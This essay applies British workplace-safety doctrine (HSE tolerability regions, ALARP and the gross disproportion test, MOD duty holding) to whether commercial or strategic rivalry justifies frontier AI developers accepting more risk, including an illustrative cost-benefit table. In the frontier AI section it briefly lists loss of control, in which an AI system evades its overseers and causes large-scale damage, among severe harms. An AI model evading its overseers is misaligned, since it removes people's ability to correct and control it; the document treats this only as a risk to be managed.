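# Risk tolerability rules and the competitive pressure to release frontier AI

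## Tolerable risk and the race to release frontier AI

In safety regulation, a tolerable risk is one that people put up with for the sake of a benefit, provided that someone keeps it under review and continues to reduce it where reasonable. British regulators developed the idea for nuclear power stations in the 1980s and later extended it to all kinds of workplaces. They use it to decide how much danger an activity may carry and what could justify that danger.

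Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models must decide how much risk to tolerate each time they release one, while competing with each other. A company that spends longer on testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and a government that requires the testing may worry that another country will pull ahead. One response is to treat this rivalry as a reason to accept more risk. Safety regulators have faced similar pleas from firms that could not afford a precaution. Armed forces have faced them too, and can set safety rules aside when an enemy makes delay dangerous.

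### Tolerating a risk and accepting it

The word "tolerable" came into British regulation through a public inquiry into a nuclear power station at Sizewell. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after another inquiry, at Hinkley Point. Until then, HSE recalled, people had tended to leave judgments about the size of industrial risks to experts, some of whom thought that public discussion would only provoke objections.

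HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is. People tolerate a risk when they want it reduced but live with it for its benefits, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly. A family living beside a chemical works may tolerate the chance of an explosion for the sake of the jobs without accepting it. A risk is unacceptable if people refuse it whatever its benefits.

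### The three regions

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme from nuclear plants to work hazards in general. HSE drew the scheme as a triangle divided into three regions, with risk rising from bottom to top.

The bottom region is "broadly acceptable". Risks here are about as small as the ones people ignore in daily life. HSE does not usually ask for more precautions, but the duty holder (the person or body legally responsible for the risk) must still take any that are reasonably practicable.

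The tolerable region lies in the middle, and HSE attaches conditions to risks that fall there. The duty holder must assess the risk on the best available evidence, keep it as low as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically in case new knowledge or techniques have changed the answer. HSE lists everyday benefits for which people typically tolerate such risks: employment, cheaper production, convenience, and supplies of electricity, food and water. The list does not include staying ahead of a rival, though HSE did not present it as complete.

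Risks in the top region are unacceptable. HSE rules out any activity there, whatever its benefits, unless changes can bring its risk down to a lower region or there are "exceptional reasons for the activity or practice to be retained". Much of the later argument about AI depends on that last phrase. HSE gave no example alongside it and did not say who may judge a reason exceptional. HSE was no more precise in 1992, when it wrote that a risk above the limit "cannot be justified in any ordinary circumstances".

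Other passages hint at what HSE might have had in mind. The closest to a worked example is the limit for workers. In 1992 HSE held that this limit was right for any substantial group, but conceded that fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, already exceeded it. HSE also doubted that a society would knowingly accept consequences like those of Chernobyl, if they were certain to follow, for any benefit except "avoiding some even greater misfortune". In 2001 it said that what is tolerable "may differ in peace or war". HSE made these remarks in passing and gave no procedure for applying them, but they are useful to anyone who wants to argue that a dangerous rival justifies a dangerous activity.

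HSE gave its reason for having a top region when it compared the criteria that regulators use. One method weighs the cost of each precaution against the harm it would prevent. Used alone, it sets no upper limit, because a large enough benefit could justify any risk. Another method starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection, and sets a maximum risk accordingly. HSE combined the two, so that the right to protection governs the top of the triangle and the weighing of costs and benefits predominates below it. HSE therefore deliberately made the upper limit insensitive to the size of the benefit. Arguments from competition are usually about the size of a benefit, or of a loss avoided, so in the top region they are supposed to fail unless they qualify as exceptional.

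### The yearly figures

HSE put numbers on the boundaries only for risks of death. The comparisons in the right-hand column come from its 1992 and 2001 accounts.

| Chance per year | What it marks | What HSE compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for the risk of death to a worker | The riskier groups in risky industries, such as mine faceworkers and roofworkers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for a member of the public | A tenth of the worker limit, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
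| 1 in 5,000 | Upper limit for an accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 people or more | The industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable, for workers and public alike | The risk of electrocution at home |

The figure for large accidents is the chance that an event happens at all, whereas the other figures are the chance that one particular person dies. It came from HSE's work on the installations at Canvey Island. HSE surveyed them, the owners made improvements, and ministers then judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The limit is therefore based on a risk the government had already decided to tolerate. In 1992 HSE applied the 1 in 5,000 figure to a Canvey accident with more than 1,500 casualties. By 2001 it was applying the same figure to an accident with 50 deaths, which looks much stricter,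 though the earlier casualties may include the injured.

HSE called all these numbers guidelines to be applied with common sense, not rigid benchmarks, and admitted that the upper limits rarely decide a case. Most British industries are well below them. In construction, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. Public concern also tends to decide whether a risk is acceptable before anyone compares it with the limits. HSE could point to only a few outright bans, such as the 1967 ban on 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose vapour is very hard to control. There is therefore little precedent for a highly valuable industry having to stop because its risks exceeded the upper limit.

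The choice between the two kinds of figure matters a great deal for AI. If a model added a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death for each of eight billion people, each person's added risk would be at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, but on average 8,000 people a year would die. HSE recognised that a risk can be low for each person and unacceptable in total. The limit for large accidents is therefore the closer analogue for AI, but it also fits badly. HSE meant it for major industrial installations and warned that it might not apply even to a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

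### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when a risk is below the upper limit, the duty holder must keep reducing it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, treats the two terms as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting, and risk specialists use ALARP.

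Under either name, the duty holder weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it further, and may refuse a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In most workplaces nobody makes this calculation, and inspectors instead compare the precautions in place with recognised good practice. Good practice applies however brief the danger, so a machine needs its guard even if someone will run it for only a few minutes. Where a technology is too new to have any good practice, HSE expects the duty holder to compare the risk with the sacrifice directly. Frontier AI is closer to that case. HSE also tells its staff that some risks will turn into harm even when the duty holder has done everything the law requires under ALARP, and calls this an uncomfortable thought.

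HSE still uses the framework and says its principles have not changed, though in June 2025 it was reviewing the ALARP guidelines it gives its inspectors. HSE describes the framework as an account of its own decisions, not as instructions for duty holders, but industry bodies use it too. HSE welcomed this in 2001, provided they remembered that a regulator's position differs from that of the firm creating the risk. The same condition would apply to an AI developer that used the framework.

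### Frontier AI and its safety frameworks

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks at or beyond the level of the most advanced existing models. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) took this definition from the British government in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and pointed out that the frontier moves as models improve. A developer is therefore at the frontier only relative to its competitors, and it can lose that position if it stops improving its models while they improve theirs.

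The severe harms at issue here, as Koessler and colleagues name them, are the acquisition of biological weapons with a model's help, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the loss of human control over AI systems, in which a system evades the people in charge of it and does large-scale damage on its own. Developers already consider such harms when they make release decisions. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In HSE's vocabulary, those companies tolerated a risk, because they added controls and went ahead for the sake of the benefits rather than treating the risk as negligible.

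A developer sets out its rules for such decisions in a safety framework, a published document that describes how the company will test its models and which safeguards it will add as they become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The vocabulary overlaps with HSE's. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable".

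However, HSE's limits are probabilities of death, while the developers' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no sign that companies had clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they were willing to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares current practice with ALARP's three-way split and finds that practice is uneven. Some developers treat a threshold as a point at which to stop, while others treat it as a point at which to add stronger safeguards. Many include no safety margin for errors in the tests.

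Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Most risk management in frontier AI is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law, so the developer is often the duty holder and also sets its own upper limit on risk. Some companies also judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. By this measure, a competitor's careless release can make a company's own release look safer.

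### Commercial and strategic rivalry

Bengio and colleagues describe competitive pressure on both companies and states. A company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious firm. States compete for economic and strategic advantage, so a government may hesitate to impose safety measures that slow its own developers, particularly if it believes other governments are not imposing comparable ones.

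One stated purpose of HSE's 2001 document was to assure the public that firms would not be allowed to expose anyone to an intolerable risk because of economic pressure. In 1992 HSE had said more bluntly that, for the more serious risks, an employer must meet certain basic standards even if doing so would put it out of business. On this view, a firm whose risks exceed the upper limit cannot use competition as an excuse. Below that limit cost does count, but it is much less clear whether lost market share is a relevant cost.

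Strategic rivalry is harder to classify than commercial rivalry. Any loss would fall on a whole population rather than on shareholders, and those who fear it may see a hostile state with the strongest AI as the greater misfortune that HSE mentioned in passing. HSE regulates workplaces and had no reason to work out what its remark about war implied. The strategic and commercial arguments are also easy to confuse, because a company whose main competitor is foreign can present its market position as a national interest. Asking who would be worse off if the company fell behind, and how, helps to separate them.

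Both pleas depend on the assumption that holding back would achieve nothing because somebody else will build the dangerous model anyway. In its 1992 discussion, HSE linked the tolerable level of risk to whether society can decline the hazard. It thought that a chance of catastrophe as high as 1 in 1,000 a year might be the most society would tolerate from a hazard it has little choice but to live with, such as a freak tide in the Thames. It thought people might reasonably demand a stricter standard for a hazard society can decline, such as nuclear power. Anyone who argues that rivals will not wait is treating frontier AI as a hazard society is stuck with, rather than one it can decline, and is therefore asking for the looser standard.

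Can either kind of rivalry justify a developer or government in accepting more risk, whether as a cost of precaution when the risk is below the upper limit or as an exceptional reason when it is above?

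## The gross disproportion test and whether lost ground to rivals counts as a cost

Below the upper limit, a duty holder can refuse a precaution because of its cost only by passing the gross disproportion test, which the English Court of Appeal set in 1949 in a case about a coal mine. If ground lost to rivals counts in the tolerable region, it has to count as part of that cost.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

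A miner's widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines, after part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed her husband. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every "travelling road", the passages miners used to get to and from their work. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr, this duty was absolute, and an owner who breached it could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach.

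Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". For that proof, the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". If the two were grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice", the owner had discharged the burden. The statute he was reading is no longer in force, but the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* explains that the older cases still influence how lawyers understand the phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. HSE gives its staff Asquith's words as the definition.

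Asquith's test favoured safety. The owner bore the burden of proof, so a doubtful case went against the owner, and it was not enough to show that a precaution cost more than it was worth. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, spending £2 million to prevent £1 million of harm is not worthwhile, but under Asquith's test a duty holder may well have to spend it. HSE illustrates the extremes by saying that £1 million is obviously too much to spend on preventing five bruised knees, but not on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

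HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major hazards such as chemical plants, gives one practical reason for tilting the test towards safety. Estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a cost of twice the benefit may not really differ from a cost equal to it. Another reason is that the firm does the calculation, and it saves money if it decides against a safety measure, while its workers and neighbours run the risk.

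The word "gross" is now in dispute. Lord Mance of the UK Supreme Court, in *Baker v Quantum* (2011), called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that asked employers only to do what was reasonably practicable. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, links his remark to a reform proposed in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). The government had commissioned that review from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to modernise nuclear regulation. The Taskforce found that lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding, and it recommended a test of plain proportionality. The government replied in March 2026, in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), that it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry while keeping the existing level of protection. It hoped to finish by the end of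 the year. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that some of the promised clarifications about risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September. HSE's published guidance still uses the gross disproportion test.

### The rule as a formula

For high hazards and new technologies, HSE may want the comparison in figures, and the rule then becomes a formula. A duty holder may refuse a precaution only if:

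*cost > disproportion factor × risk reduction × value of the harm avoided*

The risk reduction is the fall in the chance of an accident multiplied by the number of people the accident would hurt. The disproportion factor weights the calculation in favour of safety, as Asquith's test requires. With a factor of 1, the formula would be an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

HSE worked through an example in a draft checklist for judging such calculations, filed by the United Kingdom Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA) as *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004). A chemical plant with a life of 25 years has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240. HSE valued each death avoided at £1.25 million, with smaller sums for injuries, which made eliminating the risk worth £8,200 over the life of the plant. HSE thought a disproportion factor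 above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000. This sum is small for an accident that would kill 20 people because the plant has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of exploding during its whole life.

HSE has no algorithm for choosing the factor and says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it. It uses rules of thumb instead. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE had submitted to the Sizewell inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. For major hazards, HSE sets a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to the broadly acceptable region, and at least 10 at the upper limit. Inspectors use their judgment in between. *Journey to ALARP*, a set of Ministry of Defence (MOD) training slides, assigns factors of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 to successive classes of risk. Slides from a 2006 meeting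 of pipeline operators (UKOPA, 2006) put the factor at "rarely" more than about 30.

The disproportion factor rises with the risk because the Court of Appeal held in Edwards that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. UKOPA's guide for the pipeline industry, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), quotes the passage. A rising factor also fits the rest of HSE's scheme. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document for chemical sites, HSE reasoned that above the upper limit a duty holder must take precautions almost regardless of cost, which implies a very high or even infinite factor. If the factor climbs as a risk approaches the limit, the change from commercial calculation to prohibition is less abrupt. HSE admitted that it did not know what path the factor should follow up to 10, but the direction is clear enough, so the more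 dangerous an AI model is, the less its developer can rely on cost as a reason not to make it safer.

### Money, time and trouble

HSE allows the duty holder to count the expenses of a precaution, such as installation, training and maintenance. According to the draft checklist, the duty holder can also count the business it loses during a shutdown, if the shutdown's only purpose is to put the precaution in place. If the precaution then slows production permanently, the resulting losses count too. Delay is therefore a legitimate cost, and an AI developer could count the income it loses by holding a model back for testing.

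HSE counts only costs the duty holder cannot recover as a sacrifice, so when production is delayed, only the interest on it and some extra operating costs count. For example, oil left in the field while engineers work on the platform can still be extracted later. This limit applies where a plant's life depends on how long it operates rather than on the calendar. A developer can still sell a frontier model after a six-week delay, but the model's commercial life depends largely on the calendar, because newer models overtake it whether or not it has been on sale. Much of the income from those six weeks is therefore lost for good, and the developer has the stronger case for counting it as a cost.

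The developer's case is weaker on scheduling. When lost production weighs heavily in a decision to refuse a precaution, HSE expects the duty holder to show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the balance. The equivalent question for a developer is whether the testing had to wait until the model was ready to sell. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the safety cases now proposed for frontier AI, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It objects that AI researchers concentrate on the decision to deploy, whereas aerospace engineers build up their evidence from the start of development. A developer that leaves its safety work to the final weeks makes its own delay more expensive, and under HSE's approach it could not count all of that expense as a cost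 of safety.

MOD tells its staff that HSE will not consider the duty holder's size or financial position. Asquith's test weighs the sacrifice against the risk, so a start-up close to bankruptcy is held to the same standard as a rich incumbent. A developer can say that waiting six weeks would cost it a certain sum, but being unable to bear the loss does not strengthen its case.

It is less clear whether sales lost to competitors count as a cost. The draft checklist mentions market share only as something a firm may lose after a major accident, along with its reputation, share price and customers. HSE did not require firms to consider such losses but observed that they often influence decisions to invest in safer technology. In industry comments on the guidance, now among the papers of UKOPA (2025), a commenter wrote that such losses can be the dominant factor in a cost-benefit analysis. In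 these discussions, market share is therefore a reason to take precautions. The checklist does not mention market share that a firm loses because it took a precaution and its rival did not.

Sales lost during a shutdown are still business losses, and HSE does not ask who gains them. A developer could therefore plausibly count the profit on six weeks of sales, even if every customer went to a competitor. It would have more trouble counting the loss of its place at the frontier, because HSE wants costs that relate only to the safety measure, and that loss also depends on what rivals do next, how customers respond and whether the developer could catch up later.

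From society's point of view, even the lost sales look doubtful as a cost. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, which estimates what injuries cost the country, cancels out transfers from one party to another. A benefit payment, for example, is a cost to the government and an equal gain to the person who receives it. A subscription that moves from one AI developer to another is also largely a transfer, and society loses only to the extent that the customer ends up with a less suitable product. HSE's checklist does not make this adjustment. It counts safety benefits to everyone but costs only to the duty holder, which can overstate what a precaution costs the country when firms compete for the same customers.

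The same restriction excludes the strategic argument. The duty holder may count only its own costs, and HSE specifically excludes costs to members of the public. If a hostile state would gain from a company's delay, the company cannot count the resulting loss to the nation. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found a similar exclusion for nuclear power. It reported that the ALARP principle does not explicitly include wider social benefits, although regulators have sometimes used the word "trouble" to judge whether a plant should keep running. Regulators deciding individual cases cannot count the carbon emissions that a reactor would prevent. The Taskforce thought the government should consider such benefits when it decides what level of risk is tolerable, and it quoted HSE's 2001 view that this would be "quite proper" for government, as opposed to HSE.

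That division may soon shift. The Taskforce proposed that the test should include whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity. The UK government has promised legislation that would let the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety at nuclear sites, consider national security, climate and economic growth. These changes would bring British safety law much closer to admitting a strategic argument. But the power to weigh the national interest would belong to a public regulator, and a company still could not count the national interest as one of its own costs.

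### Good practice as a floor

A duty holder can argue about cost only after it has done what good practice requires. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) told inspectors to expect relevant good practice as a minimum and not normally to accept a lower standard of protection. A firm that controls the risk in some other way must show that the result is at least as safe. It cannot justify a lower standard with a cost-benefit analysis or by pointing to a rival that has already adopted one.

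HSE defines good practice as the standards it has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law, not as whatever firms do. An industry's established habits can qualify, but HSE must first be satisfied that they take account of the risks and the technical possibilities, and that they favour removing a hazard over relying on procedures and protective equipment. If competition led every firm in an industry to drop a safeguard, the recognised standard would stay the same until HSE changed it. HSE does revise standards as technology and knowledge change, but it told its major-hazards inspectors that relaxing a control would be exceptional. Its examples were a substance that turns out to be far less toxic than people thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk. Both would reduce the estimated harm, whereas a competitor's carelessness would not.

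HSE tells inspectors not to enforce an unusually high standard merely because a few employers have adopted it, and it lets a firm that has exceeded the accepted standard drop back to it. Many safeguards in frontier AI are voluntary commitments of this kind. If HSE's scheme applied, a developer could withdraw one because its rivals had not matched it, provided that it still met a recognised standard. But frontier AI has few recognised standards, so the developer would have to apply the gross disproportion test afresh and show that the safeguard's cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

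Some people in the nuclear industry think the floor set by good practice is now too high. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce describes a boiling water reactor design, standard elsewhere, that some British inspectors challenged by citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, a fundamentally different plant. One alternative would have needed a ramp and a structure 230 metres long. The inspectors eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. Wangmo reports that the nuclear regulator has since published a policy emphasising that good practice is a regulatory concept, not one prescribed in law. The floor therefore depends on judgment, and it resists competitive pressure only if the body making that judgment has nothing to gain from lowering it. A developer that decided for itself what counted as good practice would not meet that condition.

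### Short periods of higher risk

A developer might agree that its model needs another safeguard and ask only to run the higher risk for a few weeks while it finishes the work. Regulators sometimes allow this. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, ONR's policy is that a nuclear plant that fails to meet one of ONR's basic safety levels may keep operating if nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term. The operator needs a clear plan to reduce the risk as quickly as it reasonably can, and ONR will consider shutting the plant down. The concession does not cover the legal limits on radiation doses. MOD has a similar category for its own equipment. A duty holder declares a risk tolerable and ALARP for now, and sets an action and a due date for keeping it so.

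ONR reserves the concession for facilities that are already running. A new facility should meet the basic levels from the start, which makes sense because closing an old plant has consequences that delaying a new one does not. Releasing a new AI model is much more like opening a new plant. A model that millions of people already use, and that turns out to be more dangerous than its developer believed, is more like an old one. Even then, the developer would have to show that nothing more was practicable in the short term, which would be difficult if it could restrict access or switch off a feature within hours.

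The due date is also a problem for a developer that wants to relax a safeguard until its competitors slow down. Unlike an operator waiting for a replacement valve, the developer cannot say when it will restore the safeguard, because that depends on its competitors.

### A six-week delay

Suppose a developer could hold back a model for six weeks to complete a safeguard, and that this would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure such chances this precisely. Suppose also that each death avoided is worth $3 million, the disproportion factor is 10 and only one year of benefit counts. The developer takes in $17 billion a quarter, so six weeks of revenue is about $7.8 billion.

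The delay lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 8 in 10,000. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, the delay saves 0.8 lives on average. That is worth $2.4 million, or $24 million after multiplying by 10, which is less than the delay costs, so the developer can refuse to wait. If the disaster would kill 10 million people, the same delay saves 8,000 lives on average, and the benefit after multiplying by 10 is $240 billion, about thirty times the cost.

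| Deaths if the disaster happens | Average deaths avoided in a year | Benefit at $3 million per death | Benefit × 10 | Against a cost of $7.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | $2.4 million | $24 million | Developer may refuse |
| 100,000 | 80 | $240 million | $2.4 billion | Developer may refuse |
| 1 million | 800 | $2.4 billion | $24 billion | Developer must wait |
| 10 million | 8,000 | $24 billion | $240 billion | Developer must wait |

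The answer changes at about 325,000 deaths. With no disproportion factor it would change at 3.25 million, so Asquith's disproportion test affects the answer only for disasters between those two sizes. Outside that range, the answer depends on severity, whatever factor an inspector chooses. Two developers with identical revenues and probability estimates could reach opposite conclusions because one is thinking of a serious industrial accident and the other of an engineered pandemic.

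The figure of $7.8 billion probably overstates the developer's loss. It is revenue, and HSE would deduct any costs the developer saves by not running the new model. The older models would also keep earning money during the delay. If the true loss were $1 billion, the developer would have to delay the release if the possible disaster would kill more than about 42,000 people. The $7.8 billion figure could instead be too low if customers left during those six weeks and never came back.

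Suppose that $7 billion of the $7.8 billion moves to competitors. Leaving aside what customers lose by switching, society is worse off by about $0.8 billion, and the test would require waiting if the disaster would kill more than about 33,000 people. For a disaster that would kill 100,000, a developer counting its own losses could therefore refuse to wait, while a government counting the country's losses would tell it to wait. HSE's checklist supports the developer's calculation, since it counts costs to the duty holder, but HSE wrote it for plants whose shutdowns were unlikely to hand a whole market to a competitor. In an industry where customers can switch in an afternoon, I think the social calculation is more sensible for a regulator.

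Much also depends on whether the developer could add the safeguard after release. If it could, the delay would avoid only six weeks of higher risk instead of a year, and the benefits in the table would shrink to a little over a tenth of their size. The weighted benefit for a disaster with 10 million deaths would still be about $28 billion, enough to require the delay. For 1 million deaths it would be $2.8 billion, and the developer could refuse to delay. A company that runs its model on its own computers can change it after release, so it has a better case for releasing early than one that publishes the model for anyone to copy and cannot recall the copies.

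HSE would not rely on a close result. The draft checklist says that inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a cost which exceeds the threshold by less than that is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure. In the 100,000-death row, the cost is about 3.3 times the weighted benefit, which is barely enough even for chemical engineering, and estimates of AI risk are much rougher. Where uncertainty is large, or the worst case would kill many people, HSE expects duty holders to implement measures that look reasonable without waiting for a calculation to prove that they are.

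### What the test leaves out

Under HSE's own rules, the developer might never reach this calculation, because a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify a risk above the upper limit. If HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for large industrial accidents applied to AI, the example model's risk would start at five times the limit and only just fall to it after the delay. The formula would let the developer release the model without waiting, even with 1,000 lives at stake, but the limit would forbid that regardless of the $7.8 billion. For risks of this kind, the level of the upper limit matters more than how anyone counts lost sales.

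The test also assumes that a duty holder's restraint does not change what others do. If the National Coal Board had secured the roadway in Edwards, no other mine would have become more dangerous. AI developers say that if they hold back, somebody less careful may take their place, so a precaution could lower one risk and raise another.

HSE has a rule for precautions that transfer risk to other people. A chemical company might replace a large storage tank with drums, which makes the neighbours safer but endangers the workers who change the drums. The company must subtract the added danger to the workers from the benefit to the neighbours, though only to the extent that it controls that danger. A developer does not control its rivals, so under HSE's rule it could not subtract the danger of a competitor's model from the benefit of its own delay, even if that danger was real.

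The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found a related gap among British nuclear sites. Duty holders answer only for hazards they control, so a dockyard that falls behind on safety improvements can affect the safety of submarines at sea without anyone being responsible for the combined risk. The Taskforce recommended a "controlling mind" to look across all the sites, with the Ministry of Defence covering warheads and submarines and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority covering old civil plants. The UK government has agreed, and can do this because those sites all ultimately answer to it, unlike AI developers competing across national borders, who don't answer to any single government.

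## How defence accepts higher risk, and how it applies this to AI

Armed forces face opponents who will not wait for them to finish their precautions, and they have written rules for that situation. Britain's rules are in JSP 815, the Ministry of Defence's safety management system, which MOD reissued on 1 September 2026. The Health and Safety at Work Act covers MOD as an employer, so a brigadier running an exercise in Britain has much the same duty as a factory manager to keep risks ALARP. The special rules apply when a task is still dangerous after those risks have been reduced and someone wants to go ahead with it.

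### Who may accept a risk

According to the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), a risk must be "ALARP and tolerable". It is ALARP if it passes the gross disproportion test, and tolerable if the activity is worth the danger that remains. A bomb disposal team, for example, may take every practicable precaution and still face a real chance of death. MOD blurs the distinction by adding that a risk that passes the gross disproportion test is tolerable in most circumstances, but it expects somebody to answer both questions.

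For its most dangerous activities, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) names the people responsible for the risk, through a system called Duty Holding. MOD introduced the system in military aviation after a review of the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, and later extended it to other fields. Under MOD's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026), it covers activities that pose a credible risk to life and that ordinary safety arrangements do not control well enough, as well as any for which regulations require it. There are four levels of duty holder. The lowest supervises the activity from day to day, and the next oversees it. Above them, a senior duty holder, usually the head of a service, sets how much risk the lower two may hold. At the top is one of MOD's four most senior leaders, such as the Chief of the Defence Staff. Everyone below the top formally accepts a letter of appointment, and MOD tries to give them the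 money and authority to deal with the risk, including the authority to stop the activity.

In military aviation, who owns a risk depends on its size. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210* classes an accident as catastrophic if it would kill three or more defence employees or a single member of the public. If such an accident is likely at least once a year, the risk is very high and belongs to a senior duty holder. If it is likely only once in ten years, the officer one level down may own it. Owners can delegate the work of managing a risk but remain accountable for it. The regulator also warns them that only a court can decide, after an accident, whether they judged the risk correctly.

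A risk moves up the chain when it exceeds its owner's authority, competence or resources, or when people are unsure that the controls are adequate. If nobody lower down can make it ALARP and tolerable, it must go to the Secretary of State for Defence, the minister who answers to Parliament for defence safety. Any "societal risk" must also go to the Secretary of State. In aviation, this includes an event that could kill many people at once and provoke a political response. While a risk is being referred, the activity should stop unless there is an "overwhelming" operational need that a minister has already endorsed. MOD does not define "overwhelming", and it uses "should" for good practice rather than compulsory rules.

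The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026) requires leaders to escalate a risk when their existing budget cannot reduce it enough, and forbids them to delay while they look for funds locally. A commercial developer might use the same rule internally, so that a team short of time for testing had to tell the board instead of quietly testing less.

MOD's standard risk matrix would be less useful for frontier AI. Its highest severity category is "multiple fatalities", and its lowest likelihood category is anything below 5% a year. A 1 in 25 yearly chance of an accident that kills two soldiers is therefore in the same square as a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills ten million people. The rule on societal risk makes up for this, since it would refer the risk of such a disaster to a minister whichever square it was in.

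### Combat and urgency

HSE allowed risks above its upper limit only for "exceptional reasons", and gave no example. MOD's version of HSE's triangle gives "actual, or imminent combat, or saving of a life" as exceptional circumstances. MOD also repeats HSE's remark that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war, and adds that the boundaries of the tolerable region can change with the operating circumstances.

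Urgency also matters below the limit. The Military Aviation Authority tells duty holders that a risk they can tolerate for an urgent operational need may not be tolerable for a less urgent one. In MOD's general scheme, a commander facing a "very high" risk should stop the activity, except on the rare occasions when it is essential to a military task. In those cases, the commander must still scrutinise the controls, and the most senior leader or another designated risk owner must formally acknowledge the decision. Even when a task is urgent, the commander must take the precautions that are reasonably practicable.

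The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex C* (2026) applies this to deployments. Each unit has an operating envelope, the range of conditions and uses for which its commanders have prepared and equipped it. An operational commander may go outside the envelope only for an "operational imperative", which MOD defines as "military need plus time pressure". The commander must tell both the operational chain of command and the command that supplied the troops. If there is no time to do so, the commander must record the decision and report it as soon as possible. If the supplying command then judges that the risk is not ALARP and tolerable, it must refer the matter to its superiors, who may end the activity.

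The definition requires both need and time pressure. A valuable task that could wait for better equipment does not qualify, and neither does a deadline with no military purpose. A general wish to stay ahead of a rival would therefore not justify releasing or deploying an AI system early. Someone proposing to do so would have to show what military task the system was needed for and what would go wrong if it were delayed by weeks for further testing.

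### Exceptions to the law

The rules so far concern how much risk a commander may accept while the law still applies. Sometimes MOD wants the law itself not to apply, and the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 3* (2026) distinguishes three ways of arranging that:

- A **derogation** relaxes a legal requirement, so that the law applies differently for practical or operational reasons.
- An **exemption** is a formal written authorisation for all or part of a law not to apply, and usually needs the direct authority of the Secretary of State.
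- A **disapplication** is a provision, normally in the legislation itself, that all or part of the law does not apply to defence.

Where a law does not apply, MOD's policy is still to achieve results "at least as good" as the law would have required, as far as reasonably practicable. If Parliament has disapplied a law and MOD has written no rule to replace it, MOD's staff must follow the law's intent as if it applied. The qualification about practicability weakens this commitment, because fewer precautions may be practicable in a war zone than in a factory at home. But MOD has to explain why it could not match the civilian standard.

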